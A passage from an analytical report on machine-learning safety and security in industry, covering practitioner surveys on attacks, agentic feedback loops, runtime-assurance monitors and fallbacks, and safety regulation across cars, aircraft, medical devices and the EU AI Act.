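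In one respect, the practitioners took a broader view than academic researchers. Eleven of the 15 described a chain of steps instead of a single model, and five placed that chain inside a larger product. They were aware of the connections between components, even if they didn't know how an attacker could exploit those connections.

### Attacks that developers have met

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented one of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17 percent) said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions of what happened into categories.

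| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| An attack on a learned component | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing time | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Two of the five attacks were image-recognition errors in driverless cars, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In one of the clearer cases, which involved no advanced technique, workers hired to label training data delayed or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

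Five out of 139 is 3.6 percent, but the true rate of attacks could be much higher because people can report only what they notice:

share reporting an attack = share attacked × share of those who recognise the attack

If only one victim in five recognises an attack, a reported rate of 3.6 percent means that 18 percent were attacked. An adversarial input can look like an ordinary mistake by the model, and a company that keeps no records of the model in use has little chance of telling the two apart. The survey's sample may also have made the figure too high or too low. Some people declined to answer because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to them, while others may have kept attacks confidential.

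### The same problems in agents

These interviews and surveys took place before companies widely used language-model agents. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) applies the older categories of technical debt to systems in which several agents work together. The code that joins the agents becomes critical because it controls how they coordinate. Feedback loops can arise when agents repeatedly approve each other's outputs and nobody monitors the result.

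For example, suppose one agent writes a maintenance plan for a factory and another checks it. If the first agent stores each approved plan as an example for later ones, a mistake that the checker misses can spread to every later plan. If the checker draws on the same stored plans, it may also come to treat the mistake as normal. The paper describes possible causes but did not survey teams, so it does not show how many companies let agents check each other or how closely people supervise them.

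*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* recommends limiting the actions an automated system may take, with an alarm and human intervention when the system reaches the limit. This advice suits agents well. If a maintenance agent normally orders five spare parts a day, a limit of 20 would rarely interrupt it but would stop a loop that ordered thousands. The limit works even if nobody understands how the loop arose, though it would not catch a single dangerous order.

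### What researchers choose to study

Developers can learn about interactions from published research only if somebody studies them. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that researchers were putting learned components into safety-critical systems faster than they were evaluating the results. They searched 16 conferences and journals for papers from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant ones. Of these, 38 applied machine learning in safety-critical systems and 36 evaluated the safety of systems containing it. Another 74 used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, for example by finding patterns in accident records. (Some papers fell into two groups.)

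The researchers did not find the gap they expected. They then added two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport, where they found many papers applying machine learning and almost none evaluating its safety. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they chose these conferences after seeing the first result and dropped the requirement that a paper's title mention safety or risk, which increased the number of papers that merely applied machine learning. The first search had also already counted some work on the safety of driverless cars, which appeared at a specialist safety conference. Still, the survey suggests that the two kinds of research reached different audiences, which fits the divide between machine learning and safety engineering that the National Academies describe.

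Security research has a clearer imbalance. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) reviewed 52 papers on threats to such systems. Thirty dealt with attacks on the model, 15 with attacks on the data, and only seven with attacks on the system as a whole. Developers can therefore learn much more from this literature about fooling an image classifier than about what happens to the software that receives its answer.

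### Ignorance or a deliberate choice

Defences may also be weak because teams understand the risk but accept it, since ordinary fraud and software flaws cost them more. One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." (Spearphishing is sending deceptive messages to particular people.) When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security problems, answers about ordinary security outnumbered those about attacks on machine learning by 35 to 21, even though the survey was about AI.

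This can be a sensible choice. The yearly value of a defence is roughly

chance of the attack × loss × share of the loss prevented

Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance each year of losing $5 million to phishing, and training its staff would halve the expected loss. The training is worth $500,000 a year. If an attack on the company's machine learning model would also cost $5 million but has only a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a defence that prevents a quarter of the expected loss is worth $25,000 a year. The company should train its staff first, even if its engineers understand the model's weaknesses perfectly.

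The interviews support this explanation only in part. A company that had knowingly accepted the risk would have some idea of its size, but most organisations in the Microsoft study said they lacked the tools they needed and wanted guidance. The analysts who thought TensorFlow would protect them had not weighed the risk, because they didn't know it existed. Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. This suggests that some of the low concern comes from a lack of knowledge, though people who are already worried may be more likely to study the subject.

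A company can both be unaware of security threats and deliberately postpone work on security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found low awareness of these threats and attributed it to companies prioritizing working products. Managers may choose to leave security until later, and their engineers then never learn what security work is missing.

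The calculation is also less persuasive for safety-critical systems, because the company does not bear the whole loss. A bank that underestimates fraud mainly loses its own money, but if a carmaker underestimates the risk from altered road signs, pedestrians who never agreed to that risk may be hurt.

The existing surveys can't show whether teams were unaware of harmful interactions or knew about them and chose not to fix them, because they mostly ask people what they know and worry about now. Companies' own records would be better evidence. If a team recorded a harmful interaction before it caused trouble, estimated the harm and decided not to fix it, the team accepted the risk. If the interaction appears in the records only after the failure, the team probably didn't know about it beforehand. Researchers would also need records from companies that had no serious failures, since a team can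 be unaware of a harmful interaction and avoid failure by luck.

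## What standards bodies and regulators accept

Regulators can often demand the internal test results and incident records that outside researchers rarely see. When they approve a product, they give an expert judgement on evidence that the public can't fully check. The value of that judgement depends on what evidence they asked for and whether the law allowed them to refuse approval.

As of late 2026, acceptance of machine learning varies widely between fields. The FDA has authorised well over a thousand AI medical devices. European aviation officials are still working on their first detailed rules for AI, and the EU has postponed the main safety duties in its AI Act to December 2027 and August 2028.

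### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies committee's most important finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning researchers look at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate, while machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

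Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians by day and 60 percent at night, and 5 percent of its driving is at night. Its average detection rate is 97 percent, which a machine learning researcher might publish. A safety engineer would ban night driving because of the 60 percent rate. If a taxi company used the detector and made half its trips at night, the average would fall to about 80 percent.

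The committee also concluded that systems had reached the public without assurance of the properties that keep people safe. It wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to find problems after accidents. The National Academies note that, among American regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually gets involved early in a system's development, while NHTSA more often does so near the end.

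Testing alone can't meet this demand when the failures are very rare. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers, so some of the proof has to come from limited use on real roads. The committee's criticism is still fair, because it concerns what companies knew when they started. Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers, but nobody could have been sure of that before the cars carried passengers.

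Based on these findings, the committee proposes public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Researchers would then train a model to keep the risk below a limit however common each scenario turned out to be, which would expose the night-time weakness described above. The committee also calls for better ways to specify training data, to detect when a model has learned a misleading shortcut, and to express uncertainty about complicated predictions such as a cyclist's path. The National Academies judge current methods of mathematical proof to be orders of magnitude short of handling the best image models, and see no feasible way to extend them to large language models.

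### The industry's answer

Companies reply that they can adapt safety engineering to learned components. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes a process developed by a group that includes the electronics company Thales and the car-parts maker Valeo. Its main idea is to treat the data as the detailed requirements. Engineers list the conditions in the operational domain, turn each into an attribute such as weather or lighting, and collect data until they have covered the relevant combinations.

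This makes gaps in the data visible, but it takes a lot of data. Five kinds of weather, four of lighting, six of road and five of road user give 600 combinations. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 for each combination would take about 3,000 images without a mistake, or 1.8 million in total. Mattioli and colleagues accept that a valid demonstration could require millions of samples, and say that formal proof and simulation are still at an early stage. Following a careful process is also only indirect evidence that a system is safe.

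Industry also relies on the system around the model. The National Academies report, for example, that carmakers are improving the detection of unusual inputs and switching off automated driving in riskier situations.

### A learned component inside fixed limits

Many engineers pair an unreliable learned component with a simple runtime monitor that hands control to a fallback if the system is about to leave set limits. They can build and check the monitor and the fallback by conventional methods, so a regulator doesn't have to assume much about the learned component.

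Cofer, Amundson and colleagues demonstrated this design in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), with a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway on the ground. A simplified version works like this:

1. The network looks at a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line.
2. An ordinary controller uses the estimate to steer.
3. The monitor ignores the camera and works out the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.
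4. If the aircraft gets too close to the edge of the runway, the monitor takes control away from the network and brakes.

The monitor has to act early enough for the brakes to work. If the aircraft moves at speed v and at an angle θ to the centre line, the monitor takes t seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft at a rate a, and the position may be wrong by e, then

safety margin = (v × t + v² / 2a) × sin θ + e

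With a speed of 10 metres per second, an angle of up to 10 degrees, a one-second reaction, braking at 2 m/s² and a position error of 2 metres, the margin is about 8 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is about 23 metres. The centre line of a 45-metre-wide runway is only 22.5 metres from the edge, so the monitor would brake even when the aircraft was exactly on the centre line. Engineers would have to limit the speed to make the design work.

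Within that limit, the aircraft stays on the runway however bad the network is, though a poor network would make it stop too often to be useful. The guarantee does not cover other hazards, such as a collision with a vehicle on the runway. It also assumes that the monitor works when the network fails. Fog that obscures the network's camera does not affect the monitor's satellite navigation, so the two are unlikely to fail together by accident, but an attacker could jam the navigation signal.

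### When stopping is dangerous

Braking to a halt on a runway is a safe fallback only if no other aircraft is about to land there. Stopping a car on a freeway carries a similar risk. Suppose a driver approaching a stationary car takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The driver needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 117 metres from 70 mph. Stopping just after a freeway bend can therefore cause a serious crash, even if the same stop would be harmless on a city street.

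UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, accepts this risk in some circumstances. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, in its own lane if necessary. This is dangerous, but less so than driving on with nobody in control. A later amendment raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. On the assumptions above, that increases the distance a following driver needs to stop from about 45 to 147 metres.

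The fallback's risk counts towards the risk of the whole system. If the fallback stops a car in a freeway lane once every 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a serious crash, it causes 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour. That is about half the rate at which Waymo's cars have been in serious crashes from all causes. A stricter monitor would stop the car more often, and past some point the extra stops would add more risk than the monitor removed.

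Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but it requires the car to interpret its surroundings correctly, and that ability may have just failed. Cruise's car dragged a woman because it began pulling over after hitting her. When no fallback is safe enough, a regulator can bar the system from places where it would need one, as California did when it ordered Waymo's cars off freeways.

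### Factories and industrial control

IEC 61508 gives little guidance on machine learning. Its 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. Engineers may still use a technique with that label if they can justify it. According to the National Academies, standards in some other fields forbid certain uses of machine learning outright.

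*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, fills part of the gap by asking two questions about each use of AI:

- **What does the AI do?** At one extreme, it makes decisions inside a safety function. At the other, engineers have separated it so thoroughly that it can't affect safety. In between are uses such as helping to design a safety system.
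- **Can engineers show that it is safe?** In Class I, existing standards are enough. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify properties the AI must have and methods to check them. In Class III, no known methods are enough.

A small network with a few numerical inputs might belong in Class I or II. A pedestrian detector is harder to classify because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. A factory can avoid relying on AI for safety by letting it choose a robot's movements while an ordinary light barrier cuts the power when someone comes near.

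TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. The National Academies expected it to become the basis for later standards on factories, cars and industrial processes, but it was still a draft when they wrote their report.

Security agencies take a more cautious view. In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They accept AI for other work, such as predicting when a pump will need repair, provided that people remain responsible and the plant can run without the AI.

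The advice is not binding and rests more on the agencies' judgement than on new experiments, but it fits the evidence on prompt injection. A plant's existing safety controls also tend to be simple and well tested, so a language model would have to be extremely reliable to improve on them.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but meet a situation their designers did not plan for. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe was the second kind of failure. No part had broken, but the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

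Engineers following ISO 21448 look for dangerous situations and make them less likely or less harmful. The hardest to handle are those nobody has thought of yet. Engineers can estimate roughly how many remain from how often testing still turns up new ones. If a car has completed 1,000 test drives and met 30 kinds of situation exactly once, they can use a statistical rule called Good–Turing to estimate that it will meet about 0.03 new kinds per drive (30/1,000). At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would at first meet about 300 new situations daily. Most would probably be harmless, but the engineers could not claim to have seen nearly everything.

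ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to learned components. It covers how engineers set safety requirements for a model, choose and check its data, and monitor it in use. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a company to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum distance for road tests. This lets the standard cover new kinds of vehicle, but compliance shows the public only that an assessor found the argument complete and reasonable. Two companies could both comply even if one's product is much riskier than the other's.

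For cars, the law matters more than the standards. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal rules, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Countries that apply Regulation No. 157 require approval before sale, and a car must pass a set list of scenarios to get it. The National Academies committee compares this to a driving test, but says test tracks can't cover enough conditions. It wants accurate simulations to supplement them, with experts regularly changing the scenarios so that companies can't design their cars just to pass the test.

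### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI by how it shares work with people. The examples in this table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Sorting sensor records |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand or decide | Warning pilots that they may overrun the runway |
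| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | Changing course with the pilot watching |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Flying a cargo drone |

EASA asks for more evidence as the risk rises and as people rely more on the AI. An applicant should state what the system is for and the conditions it may operate in, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the system in normal, abnormal and extreme cases. A software tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. But EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

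These rules are not final. EASA published its first detailed proposal in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA says on its consultation page that it expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety.

The industry standard that would explain how to comply is also late. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* lists the reasons engineers can't rely on existing aviation standards for AI. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on a replacement, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft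 with a target of 31 December 2026.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. This matters because a test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The FAA plans to move gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

European officials seem likely to do the same. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals might be for runway-overrun warnings, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. If such a system misses a danger, the pilots are in roughly the same position as they would be without it, unless they have come to depend on the warning. A false warning could also lead a pilot to abandon a safe landing.

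### Medical devices and Utah's pilot

In medicine, an AI product usually advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies note that this generally conflicts with safety engineering, where engineers are expected to prove before use that a system is safe without human help. The arrangement makes approval easier but relies heavily on the doctor.

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. Since 2022, however, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

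The value of such a plan depends on the test it sets. Suppose a plan allows an updated breast-screening model if it finds at least 85 percent of the cancers in a test set of 400. A version that found 352 (88 percent) would pass. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from about 84 to 91 percent, so the same version would fail if the plan required the whole interval to be above 85 percent. A plan also can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, such as a hospital's new way of taking images.

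Utah is testing how much supervision a prescribing system needs. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a pilot that began in October 2026. An AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Supervision loosens in stages:

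1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A doctor reviews each decision afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3 percent, and if the first 500 contain none, that it is below 0.6 percent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500. Five hundred prescriptions would be far too little evidence for heart drugs, but would be more reasonable for skin creams, where a mistake usually does less harm.

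The last stage is the weakest. If a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 1 percent, the doctor has only an 18 percent chance of seeing an error in a given week, and would take five or six weeks on average to find one. The stages are also defined by numbers of patients, so reaching the 500th patient is evidence of safety only if errors found along the way can delay or stop the next stage.

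### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep automatic records, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, delaying these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

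A shortage of standards was one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems in October 2026.

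The amendments also clarify an exemption for older products. If a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning products already in use, but gives them a reason to release products early and avoid major improvements afterward.

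The Act's duties apply to cars, aircraft and now industrial machinery indirectly, through their own safety laws. For machinery, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that officials must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules, which leaves them more freedom.

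Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker, the emergency brake doesn't engage, and the forklift keeps no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also fear that officials will narrow the definition of a "safety component" to exclude such a brake.

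The current definition clearly covers it, because the definition includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people. The date is also no later than the one for medical devices. Some record-keeping will start sooner, because from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation requires control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour to be able to record data on their safety-related decisions. But Ståhl and Romani are right that workers must wait for the AI Act's full safeguards. The wait could get longer if the Commission finishes the new machinery rules late, and the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines.

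### Evidence about attackers

Most of these regimes first addressed accidents and added security later. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity, and IEC 61508 refers engineers to other standards for it. The table compares what manufacturers must show about attackers under each regime.

| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Cars in the EU | UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to find and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life |
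| Cars in the US | NHTSA publishes advice but has no binding cybersecurity standard |
| Aircraft in the EU | Certification rules for large aircraft require protection against unauthorised electronic access |
| Medical devices in the US | Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws |
| Machinery in the EU | From January 2027, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger |
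| High-risk systems under the AI Act | Makers must address data poisoning and adversarial inputs where appropriate |

Most of these rules are mainly about people breaking into computers. An attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign or a written notice in front of a robot without breaking into anything, so a manufacturer could protect its networks very well and never test for either attack. The AI Act is the clearest exception because it names attacks on the model itself.

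Even there, the duty may be narrower than it looks. Under the amended Act, a product that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law, the Cyber Resilience Act, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act is mostly about ordinary software flaws, so an assessor will have to decide whether a declaration under it covers adversarial inputs.

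None of these rules sets a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum number of attempts by testers. One company could comply after trying a few published attacks, and another after paying specialists to attack its product for months. The EU's harmonised standards could set a common test, but the one published in October 2026 is about quality management.
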